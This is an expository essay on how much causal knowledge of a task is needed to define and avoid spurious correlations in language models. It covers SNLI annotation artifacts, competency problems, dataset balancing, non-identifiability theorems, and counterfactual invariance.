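# How much causal knowledge of a task is needed to define and avoid spurious correlations in language models

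## What a spurious correlation is, and the causal terms needed to discuss it

In work on language models, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of a text and the correct answer that a model should not rely on, even if doing so raises its score. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it informally as a model's dependence on some aspect of its input that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they admit that people mostly know such correlations when they see them. Under this definition, the analyst has to decide what shouldn't matter, and it isn't obvious whether the analyst can do so from the training data alone or must also know how the texts and their labels came about.

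### Annotation artifacts in inference data

The best-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program must decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), conflicts with it or does neither. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 such pairs. About 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are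 running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false).

On average, each worker wrote about 75 false captions, which was a reason to look for quick methods. One is to negate something. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the premise has a woman selling bamboo sticks and the false caption says she is *not* taking money for them. Another is to say that the people are sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity in a photo. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Hypotheses with "no" were contradictions 84% of the time, and those with "sleeping" 88%. Researchers call these traces of the writing process annotation artifacts.

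Both groups then trained a classifier (a program that picks one label from a fixed set) on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, so accuracy should be about one in three. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which used only the presence of words and word pairs, got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later corpus with premises from fiction, letters and telephone speech, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI.

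To test whether models that read both sentences took the same shortcut, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right (easy) and pairs it had got wrong (hard). The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. This is plausible but not certain, because the pairs the classifier got wrong may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

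Those models are museum pieces now, but the problem survived a change of writer. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to three language models of the 2023 generation: GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b. A small text classifier that saw only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, against 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written sentences. Negation words marked contradictions again. GPT-4 had also found a favourite way of contradicting a caption, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" turned up more than 10,000 times in its training set. (Proebsting and Poliak studied raw output on purpose. Filtering might remove some of this.)

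A model that learned these habits can make errors on other text. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that negation goes with contradiction in crowdsourced sentences but not in text produced under more natural conditions. No single example in the corpus is wrong. Gururangan and colleagues locate the fault in the distribution of examples, which makes it awkward to repair. If you delete the contradictions that contain "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which replaces the old artifact with a new one.

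However, a high score on the hypothesis alone does not always mean an artifact. On another of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, their classifier scored 86.6%, against 65.4% for the most common label. Many hypotheses in that dataset state that something was sentient, and the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". A person could do the same without a premise, knowing that experts are people and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different category of bias that is "not strictly wrong" as language understanding. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether a regularity comes from the world, as it does here, or from the habits of paid caption writers.

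### The causal vocabulary

Here, X is the text, Y is the label to predict, and Z is an attribute, meaning a property of the text or its origin that an analyst thinks should not affect the prediction. In the inference case, X is the pair of sentences, Y is one of the three labels, and Z might be the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis.

Negation is an imperfect example of Z because it can affect the label. Removing "not" from "The dogs are not running" turns a contradiction of the dog caption into an entailment. Negation should be irrelevant to the label only when considered without the premise. An actor's name in a film review is a clearer example of Z, because swapping one name for another doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

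A causal graph shows which variables cause which others, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Feder and colleagues take an arrow to mean only that the first variable may affect the second. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules the effect out. For example, someone who draws a graph of film reviews with no arrow from the actor's name to the sentiment is assuming that a name by itself never makes a review positive.

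An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the process as it is. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, someone intervenes on the cuisine by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and expects the predicted sentiment to stay the same. Comparing reviews of Mexican restaurants with reviews of Indian ones is not an intervention, and the restaurants may also differ in quality.

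A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case under an intervention. X(z) is the text that would have existed had the attribute been z, all else equal. For example, if z is Indian cuisine, X(z) is the review that the same diner, equally pleased, would have written after an Indian meal. Nobody observes both versions, and an editor who swaps one word can only approximate the missing one. Even the approximation can be hard to picture, as when Feder and colleagues ask the reader to imagine converting a book review into a restaurant review while keeping everything else constant.

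Y and Z can also be associated when neither affects the other. In confounding, a common cause produces the association. Suppose, as Veitch and colleagues do, that books get warmer reviews than other products and that people who buy books click "helpful" more readily. Warm reviews will then get more helpful votes, even if their warmth doesn't make them more helpful. In selection, the association comes from which examples enter the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will look like the better genre. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether such a dependency is spurious, since genre may be a reasonable clue to the rating in some applications.

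The remaining distinction is whether the text or the label comes first. In the causal direction, the text produces the label, as when site users read a product review and vote on whether it helped. In the anti-causal direction, the label produces the text, as when a viewer who has settled on two stars writes a review to match. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, determine the direction by asking which of the two existed first and whether the other was generated from it. On their account, the direction depends on how the data was collected, so the same task can run either way. Guessing an author's intention from a message is anti-causal if the author declared the intention before writing, but causal if a stranger read the message and labeled its intention afterwards.

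By that criterion SNLI is mostly anti-causal, because workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. But for about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, Bowman and colleagues also had four more people read both sentences and choose a label. The official label for these pairs was the majority choice among the five people, including the writer, and in 6.8% of the pairs it differed from the label the writer had intended. The label in the test set is therefore partly an effect of the text.

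### A correlation that fails in deployment

An example from Feder and colleagues has higher stakes than the artifacts in SNLI, which mostly made a benchmark less reliable. A medical research centre trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis (Y) from the text of patient records (X) from several hospitals (Z). The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition, perhaps because one of them specialises in it, and in house style, such as the boilerplate at the top of each record. Style is unrelated to the diagnosis within each hospital, but it predicts the diagnosis across the combined records because it indicates which hospital a record came from. The classifier therefore learns to use formatting, and its accuracy falls on records from hospitals outside the training set.

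Feder and colleagues draw two conditions from this: some factor Z must carry information about both the text and the label Y in the training data, and the link between Z and Y must not be guaranteed to hold outside that data. They do not count every unstable association as spurious. For example, the word "boring" probably counts more against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but it bears directly on the reviewer's verdict in both cases.

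The arithmetic of the failure is short. For a stylistic feature *s* that is related to the diagnosis only through the hospital, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, split the prediction into two parts:

P(Y | s) = Σ_z P(Y | z) · P(z | s)

P(z | s), which describes how well the style identifies the hospital, can stay the same for years, while P(Y | z), the rate of the condition at each hospital, can change suddenly. Tan and colleagues call a change in P(Y | z) provenance shift when the causal graph stays the same.

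*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) uses 4,405 social-history notes labeled for drug abuse. Of the notes from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% were positive, compared with 19.8% of those from intensive care patients in the public MIMIC-III database. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of the notes containing a certain stock phrase come from Washington. Based on the phrase alone, the probability that a note is positive is 0.9 × 41.1% + 0.1 × 19.8%, or about 39%. If Washington later switches to routine screening and its rate drops to 10%, the correct probability falls to about 11%, but a classifier trained on the earlier notes will still estimate 39% from the phrase.

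Ding and colleagues measured how much a spurious correlation can harm performance. They trained models on a sample in which half the Washington notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes were positive, then varied the balance in the test data. They scored each model on how well it found the positive notes, with 1 as the best possible score. A plain model based on word occurrence scored between 0.87 and 0.95, and it did worst when MIMIC supplied an unusually large share of the positives. A version that averaged its predictions over the two possible sources stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, so the plain model's loss was real but modest. When Washington's share of the positives grew instead, the plain model scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the averaged version, because the spurious correlation from training still held and had become stronger.

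The hospital case also shows that these terms can be hard to apply to real data. Both papers draw the source as a common cause of the text and the label, which makes it a confounder. Yet Ding and colleagues think the gap between 41.1% and 19.8% probably reflects how the two sites sampled their notes rather than how common drug abuse was at either, which seems closer to selection. The averaging remedy works only if someone has recorded the source of each training note. If the source is hidden and the data contain no proxy for it, Tan and colleagues consider the shift mathematically intractable to identify.

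### The claim that domain knowledge is indispensable

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Jacob Eisenstein (2022) doubts that anyone will write down a complete causal model of a language, one that covers every fluent sentence, but he thinks people can often state a partial one. For example, the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the identities of the actors, though not independent of them. An actor may appear mostly in good films, so sentiment is not independent of the actor's name, which can predict praise. It is still invariant to the name, because replacing the name in a given review would leave the praise intact.

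Eisenstein then reads four families of existing tools as ways of putting such partial models to work:

- Stress tests edit the input and check whether the prediction stays the same or changes, as it should.
- Data augmentation adds edited or newly written examples to the training set.
- Causally motivated regularisers are penalty terms that push a model in training towards a statistical pattern that the causal graph implies.
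- Worst-group metrics score a model on the group of examples where it does worst, for instance positive reviews of films with a disliked actor.

In his view, each of them enforces or tests an invariance specific to a particular task, and someone who knows the task generally has to identify that invariance. He also argues that without such domain knowledge, people can reach "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness", and he supports this claim with a small artificial grammar of review sentences.

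The thesis makes a claim about definitions and a claim about practice, and the first could be true without the second. Perhaps nobody can *define* a spurious correlation from the training data alone, yet some method still removes most of the harmful ones. "Domain knowledge" can also mean very different amounts of knowledge. Saying that actors' names don't change a reviewer's opinion takes one line, but drawing a graph that settles the direction of causation and distinguishes confounding from selection requires much more. Specialists do not always agree on the direction of causation, either. Jin and colleagues class review sentiment as anti-causal, while Eisenstein lets the text cause the label in his own example and calls the distinction vexed. The thesis therefore still has to be tested by finding out what knowledge of a task each tool needs, and whether any tool works with less.

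## Whether the training data alone can show which correlations are spurious

If the labeled texts alone showed which features to distrust, nobody would need causal knowledge of the task. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rule that comes close to making that possible. The paper notes that work on dataset artifacts rarely explains what makes one correlation spurious and another legitimate. Under its rule, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label counts as spurious in any task that requires understanding language, so researchers don't have to decide which ones are legitimate.

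### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no feature, taken alone, changes the probability of any label. With two labels, and features x_i that are either present or absent, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i

For SNLI, which has three labels, the figure would be one third. Eisenstein calls a feature that meets this condition marginally uninformative. Such a feature can still help predict the label when combined with others. Gardner and colleagues treat words as the simple features for most of their analysis and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

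Their argument starts from how words combine to give a sentence its meaning. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one or a metaphor, so a competent reader wouldn't call a review positive from that word alone. Film reviews that contain it tend to be positive because reviewers often use it in praise, which has little to do with how words combine. A model that learns this correlation can score well without working out how the words in a review fit together.

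Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but they want to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. The rule is persuasive for that purpose, because a model can pass a test that contains shortcuts without having the skill being tested. The rule is broader than the argument supports as a definition of spuriousness, because a competent reader can also know that "amazing" usually signals praise while still noticing the "not" in front of it.

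### How biased writing shows up in word counts

Real datasets don't meet the condition, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason as a form of selection. Suppose that texts containing "amazing" start out half positive and half negative, and a worker draws one. If it is positive, it goes into the dataset. If it is negative, the worker throws it back with probability r and draws again. Among the "amazing" texts that end up in the dataset, the share of positive ones is

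P(Y = 1 | "amazing") = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share of such texts that are positive stays at one half when r = 0, rises to two thirds when r = 0.5, and reaches one when r = 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles the effect of human bias on a dataset, not that people write this way.

Collecting more text from the same workers doesn't help. The measured share gets closer and closer to 1/(2 − r), so the bias stays the same size and becomes easier to detect. This also gives a simple test. If p̂ is the share of a word's occurrences that go with one label, n is the number of occurrences and p₀ is the share expected without bias, then

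z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

A large z means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation. For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold to account for testing 28,000 words at once. Under this threshold, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact if it appears with one label in at least roughly 57% of cases. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the cutoff is only about 36%, slightly above the one third expected by chance.

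A very large number of SNLI words failed the test, including some unexpected ones. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral hypotheses, and "there" had the highest for entailed ones. The sample captions in the SNLI instructions may have contributed to this, because the true one began with "there" and the possibly true one contained "to". Gardner and colleagues list priming by instructions among the sources of bias, but word counts can't show what caused this pattern.

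Models learn these weaker associations too. Gardner and colleagues tested a version of ALBERT, a small pretrained language model, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. They gave it single words with no other text and, for each label, compared its predictions on the 50 words with the highest z scores and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a similar model trained on RTE, a far smaller inference dataset, the gap was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are strange inputs. The model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

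The test can also flag correlations that aren't artifacts. Gardner and colleagues applied it to the question of whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun before it ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). Some combinations of verb and preposition occurred almost entirely with one answer. One was "have" with "of", which a footnote exempts because an "of" phrase hardly ever attaches to "have" in ordinary English. The exemption seems right, but it depends on knowing English. On the counts alone, "have" with "of" looks much like the association between "nobody" and contradiction.

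### Removing artifacts by local edits

The remedy Gardner and colleagues examine most closely is editing examples. Someone makes a small change to a text from the dataset, labels the result and adds it to a new collection. Gardner and colleagues ask when the words in that collection would stop predicting the label.

Under strong simplifying assumptions, they prove that the edited data can be unbiased in only three ways. The original data can already be unbiased, which makes the edits unnecessary. The editor can switch every feature every time, which for text would mean inserting every absent word. Or the edits can reverse the label half of the time, which makes the new label random, so no word in the edited text can predict it. If every edit reverses the label instead, a word that marked positive reviews and that the editor leaves in place will mark negative ones in the edited text.

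Gardner and colleagues compared this with edits that an earlier project had made to two datasets. In BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the typical word had a label-change rate of 43%, and after editing almost no word predicted the answer more strongly than would be expected by chance. In IMDb film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. These results fit the theory, but they cover only two datasets, and Gardner and colleagues concede that human edits never meet the independence assumptions in the proof.

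The procedure also uses knowledge from outside the dataset, because a person has to read each changed text and judge whether the change affected the label. No one could have determined this from the original word counts.

### The pizza grammar

Eisenstein checks the competency rule against his artificial grammar, which is small enough to work through by hand. Every sentence has a food, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "the pizza is delicious". The sentiment is Y, and the food is the attribute Z. The grammar is defined so that the verb and adjective determine the sentiment and the food has no effect.

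A number α controls how often each food goes with each sentiment:

P(pizza, positive) = P(sushi, negative) = (1 + α)/4

P(pizza, negative) = P(sushi, positive) = (1 − α)/4

When α = 0.4, 35% of the sentences praise pizza, 35% criticise sushi, 15% criticise pizza and 15% praise sushi. A sentence about pizza is therefore positive with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7. But changing "the pizza is delicious" to "the sushi is delicious" leaves the sentiment positive. A classifier that relies on the food will do badly wherever diners prefer sushi. With α = −0.4, for example, only 30% of pizza sentences are positive.

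Two more numbers set how often the sentences use negation. A share β₊ of the positive sentences have the form "is delicious", and the rest have the form "isn't disappointing". A share β₋ of the negative sentences have the form "is disappointing", and the rest have the form "isn't delicious". If both shares are 0.5, each form makes up a quarter of the data. Half of the sentences with "is" are then positive, and so are half of those with "delicious", so neither word alone predicts the sentiment, even though changing either one reverses it.

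Real reviewers use negation less often than that. The table compares the balanced case with one in which a tenth of the sentences contain a negation (β₊ = β₋ = 0.9), with α at 0.4 in both.

| Word | Share positive, negation in half of sentences | Share positive, negation in a tenth of sentences | Effect of replacing it with its alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| is | 0.5 | 0.5 | reverses the sentiment |
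| delicious | 0.5 | 0.9 | reverses the sentiment |

When negation is rare, the competency rule flags both "pizza" and "delicious" as spurious, and "delicious" has the larger deviation. Anyone who removed the largest deviations first would therefore start with the word that carries the meaning. The rule doesn't flag "is" in either case. That is harmless if the aim is to catch shortcuts, but it means that an unflagged word may still be relevant to the label.

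In fairness to Gardner and colleagues, "delicious" is not a perfectly reliable clue. Its figure of 0.9 depends on how rare negation is, which varies between kinds of text, and a classifier that read only the adjective would do no better than chance in the balanced case. Eisenstein accepts this but argues that the two correlations differ in kind. People who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than people for whom "delicious" is an insult.

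The condition is also nearly impossible to satisfy. Even this tiny grammar meets it only when α is exactly 0 and both β₊ and β₋ are exactly 0.5, and a larger grammar would need more such exact balances. Suppose that people negate a little more often when they complain, so that β₊ is 0.95 and β₋ is 0.8. Then 83% of sentences containing "delicious" are positive, and even for "is" the share is 54%. This can happen without any annotator bias, and Eisenstein thinks that Gardner and colleagues focus too narrowly on annotators as the cause.

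Eisenstein therefore keeps the statistical criterion as a first filter. A feature that has no association with the label can't be a spurious correlation, but most features that are associated with it are not spurious in the causal sense. He would concentrate on those that shouldn't affect the label under a plausible causal model, such as the food. But in the grammar, "isn't" affects the sentiment just as the adjective does, so a causal model gives no reason to single it out. Yet the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI was one of the findings that started this research, and Eisenstein says that objecting to it needs further justification.

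### How far to balance a dataset

Researchers already commonly added or removed examples until suspicious features no longer predicted the label, and the competency rule took this practice to its limit. VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures, pairs each question with a second picture for which the answer is different. Other datasets drop the examples that are easy for a model. There is some evidence that this helps. Earlier work had found that models generalised better when trained on a subset of ambiguous SNLI examples, and Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in that subset than in a random sample of the same size.

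*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing can't remove every spurious correlation from a dataset. It describes an arms race in which stronger models solve each filtered dataset within a year or two, and researchers then filter the next one more strictly. The best score on SWAG, a test of everyday inference, rose from 59% at its release to 86%, and the best score on HellaSWAG rose from 47% to 93%. These gains don't prove that the models relied on correlations the filtering missed, since better models may just be better at the task.

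Their argument from small examples is stronger. Suppose a training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word appears in one positive and one negative phrase, so the set satisfies the competency rule. A model can still learn the set by memorising pairs of words, but it will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good". Balancing single words is therefore not enough, and the obvious next step is to balance pairs as well.

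Balancing combinations of features can remove the information a model needs to learn the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of the XOR function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, so the four possible cases are already balanced for single inputs, and a model can learn the function only from the combinations. Balancing those combinations requires adding a copy of each case with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. Similarly, if a designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document, no signal remains in the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the useful ones, and whether an algorithm could find it.

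Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balancing these correlations away is desirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, as with an unwanted gift, but a reader without them would understand very little. Balancing them away would remove common sense along with the habits of caption writers. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

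So they treat gifts and gender differently, although both can appear in a dataset as an association between a word and a label. Their reasons are about the world and about harm, and can't be found by counting words.

### Two causal stories for one dataset

No statistic computed from the training data, including the competency rule, can show which correlations are spurious without added assumptions or information, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN*. They call a feature invariant if it is a direct cause of the label, because the probability of the label given its causes stays the same when other parts of the process that generates the data change. They ask whether labeled examples pooled from several sources can reveal which features are invariant when nobody has recorded which source each example came from.

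A hypothetical review site illustrates the difficulty. Y is whether readers vote a review helpful, X₁ is whether the review gives detailed reasons, and X₂ is whether the page shows the words "Top review". Each feature matches Y 80% of the time, and the two features are independent given Y.

On one account, readers vote for detailed reviews and the site then marks the reviews that got votes, so detail (X₁) causes votes (Y) and votes cause the mark (X₂). A fair coin toss sets X₁, which is copied to Y with probability 0.8, and Y is then copied to X₂ with probability 0.8. On the other account, the mark leads readers to vote for a review, and writers who get votes come back to add detail. Then X₂ causes Y and Y causes X₁, and the same procedure generates the data starting with X₂ and ending with X₁.

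Both accounts give the same data. Both features match the label with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, only the detail matches with probability 0.16, only the mark matches with the same probability, and neither matches with probability 0.04. Any significance test or neural network therefore receives the same numbers whichever account is true. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two features either, because a classifier that follows either one scores 80%, and no combination of the two does better.

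The choice matters when the site changes. Suppose that detail earns the votes, and the site starts giving the mark to new reviews that have few votes, so that the mark matches the votes only 10% of the time. A classifier that relies on detail still scores 80%, while one that relies on the mark scores 10%. If the mark causes the votes instead, the classifier that relies on detail is the unreliable one, because it would fail if writers could no longer edit their reviews.

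Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to any set of invariant and spurious features that a dataset might contain. The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be split up in any order:

P(X₁) · P(Y | X₁) · P(X₂ | Y, X₁) = P(X₂) · P(Y | X₂) · P(X₁ | Y, X₂)

The left side describes a process that starts with X₁, and the right side one that starts with X₂. Lin and colleagues show how to build the second process explicitly, using random noise for whatever the features don't determine. So for any dataset, another explanation with different invariant features fits exactly as well.

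The rival process may be absurd. One could contrive a process in which the food in a review determines its sentiment and the adjective is only a consequence. An English speaker would reject this immediately, but would be using knowledge of English to do so.

The result also holds when the label produces both features instead of being an effect of the text. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) find the same tie in such a model in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They study how to classify graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, and also use an example with two 80% features. The spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time in one source and 70% in another, while the invariant feature matches it 80% of the time in both. In an equal mix of the two sources, both features match the label 80% of the time, and swapping them leaves the mixed data unchanged.

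### What extra information is enough

In that example, the feature that moves between 90% and 70% can be distinguished from the one that stays at 80% if someone has recorded which source each training example came from. Methods that train on separate environments use this difference, but they need sources that differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a simple linear model that if the spurious relation is the same in every source, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. They also show that one sufficient condition for identifying them requires at least one more source than there are independent spurious directions. That could be a large number for text, although fewer sources can be enough when the spurious variation has a simple structure. Finally, they construct cases in which the data identify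 the invariant features but no fast algorithm can find them, provided that an unproven assumption about a related problem holds.

Lin and colleagues show that a full record of sources is not always needed. Their method uses side information about each example, such as when or where it was collected, to divide the data usefully. The side information must meet two conditions. It must add nothing about the label once the invariant features are known, and for every spurious feature, it must allow some division of the data in which that feature's relation to the label differs between the parts. They prove that, under some further assumptions, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

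One experiment tested smile detection in photos of celebrities, using data in which smiling was correlated with gender. The method had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Ordinary training scored 47.6% on the worst test set. The method did no better than that with one annotation, but reached 67.3% with seven. A method given the gender groups reached 75.0%.

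Choosing the side information takes some causal knowledge. Lin and colleagues advise using what is known about the path between it and the label, and excluding anything that directly causes the label or directly results from it. In recognising land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5% on a new continent, with ordinary training at 58.3%). They attribute this to climate itself helping to predict what grows somewhere, which breaks their first condition. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify such conditions without further assumptions.

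Chen and colleagues assume that one of the two features is consistently more strongly related to the label than the other. This rules out the tie at 80%, but it doesn't by itself identify the feature to trust. In an example that Lin and colleagues use, one feature matches the label 75% of the time and the other 85%, and either can be the invariant one without violating the assumption. To tell the two apart, Chen and colleagues' method uses an assistant model, which must pick up the unstable feature.

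None of these experiments used text, but the theorem applies to text as much as to photos, because it assumes nothing about what the features are.

### Whether simplicity or pretraining can break the tie

When two explanations fit the training data equally well, a learning algorithm still selects one, and it may tend to select the right one. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. A preference for simple rules is the most familiar example, and the knowledge a language model gains from pretraining might be another.

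Lin and colleagues tested several algorithms on a pair of image tasks that reveal such a preference. Both tasks use coloured pictures of handwritten digits. Their training sets have the same statistics, with the label matching the digit's shape 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. Shape is the invariant feature in one task, and colour is in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

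| Method | Test accuracy when shape is invariant | Test accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources from a biased first model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which has the true sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Each method that isn't given the sources does well on one task and badly on the other. Ordinary training relies on colour both times, perhaps because colour is simpler than shape or because it is the stronger clue. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. EIIL relies on shape both times, so it looked like a success when researchers tried it only on the usual version of the task. Its inductive bias suited that benchmark, and whoever chose the benchmark knew that shape was supposed to matter.

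Another reason to doubt simplicity in language is that one small word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the correct rule is very sensitive to small changes in the input. Gardner and colleagues point out that a random sample of texts hardly ever contains two that differ in a single word. A less sensitive rule, such as "amazing means positive", can therefore fit the sample, and a learner that prefers simple rules may choose it. Simplicity doesn't help a learner choose between "pizza" and "delicious", because both are single words.

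The more serious reply is based on pretraining. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a 2025 paper, argues that many solutions will fit any given data, that a learner needs inductive biases to select one, and that pretraining can give a network quite different biases from those it would have if it started from scratch. A model that has read a lot of English has seen "delicious" used to praise many kinds of food, so it could reasonably trust that word over "pizza" even if both predicted the label equally well in a new dataset.

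If so, the model gets its answer from text outside the task's training data. That is a form of domain knowledge, although no person wrote it down. The reply is therefore consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem, but it challenges the idea that a human expert has to supply the knowledge. Experiments are needed to show whether pretrained models choose well.

The evidence so far is mixed at best. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports on language models fine-tuned (trained further) on texts with conflicting information, in which features such as the name of the source marked the competing versions. When equal amounts of other data supported two features, the models' preference score was close to 0.5, which means almost no preference. When the support was unequal, they came to prefer the feature with more support, and more strongly as its majority grew. For these features, pretraining did little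 to create a preference, and the models followed the statistics of the new data once the support was unequal. However, the features were fairly arbitrary, and a model has little reason to trust one source name over another. Words like "pizza" and "delicious" would be a fairer test. Models do prefer formal writing, as the paper's title indicates, but formality is hardly a reliable sign of truth.

Pretraining also didn't stop the ALBERT model from associating single words with SNLI labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky give another example with RoBERTa, a pretrained model fine-tuned on film reviews. The model classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, though the sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. Under each of three methods of analysis, "great" or "surprise" ranked among the three most influential words.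 This example is a single sentence, and both models are small and old, so larger ones may well do better.

Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest relying more on pretraining and less on fine-tuning. A model given a few dozen examples, or none, has little chance to learn the habits of the people who wrote a large training set. They add that such a model may still have picked up spurious correlations from the pretraining text.

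Two later studies make that worry more concrete, though they look at general biases in models' answers, not the features of one task. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers swapped instruction data between pretrained models and measured 32 cognitive biases. The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares Olmo-3-7B before and after fine-tuning. The more consistently the fine-tuned model favoured an answer when the question was reworded, the more often that answer had already been the favourite before fine-tuning. If the pretraining text had linked a certain food with bad reviews, the model could bring that link to a new task and break the tie in favour of the wrong feature.

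## Definitions that use a causal model, and their rivals

If the training data can't settle which features are spurious, a definition has to draw on something else. Veitch and colleagues use counterfactual texts. The analyst names an attribute Z that shouldn't influence predictions. A predictor f, meaning any rule that turns a text into a predicted label, is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

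The definition allows exceptions only if their total probability is zero. In the restaurant example, f must give the same answer for a diner's review of a Mexican meal and for the review's Indian counterpart. A model that gives different answers relies on a spurious correlation with cuisine, provided the analyst was right to rule cuisine out.

The equation is a condition on the model, so a model can satisfy it even when cuisine and sentiment are strongly associated in the training reviews. Satisfying it does not make a model accurate, since a classifier that calls every review positive also satisfies it. The useful goal is therefore the most accurate invariant predictor. Because nobody observes both reviews, Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. These conditions depend on the causal direction.

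### Three parts of a text

Suppose a shop wants to predict whether readers will find a product review helpful (Y), and its model changes its answer when someone changes "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". The shop decides that sentiment (Z) shouldn't matter. Topic, tone and writing quality may all affect the votes, and sentiment may affect some of these in turn. In principle, an analyst could list every such property and draw the arrows between them, but Veitch and colleagues call this "a herculean task". They divide the text into three parts instead:

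- X_Z^⊥ is the part that Z doesn't influence, though it may influence Y. The shoe size the reviewer ordered might belong here.
- X_Y^⊥ is the part that doesn't influence Y, though Z may influence it. The choice between "great" and "bad" belongs here if readers pay no attention to it when they vote.
- X_{Y∧Z} is the part that Z influences and that in turn influences Y. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers.

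Veitch and colleagues prove that if Z is discrete, the part X_Z^⊥ exists, and a predictor is invariant to Z exactly when it depends only on that part. The analyst has to name Z and say how it may be related to Y, but doesn't have to say which words belong to X_Z^⊥. Training then has to find a predictor that uses only that part.

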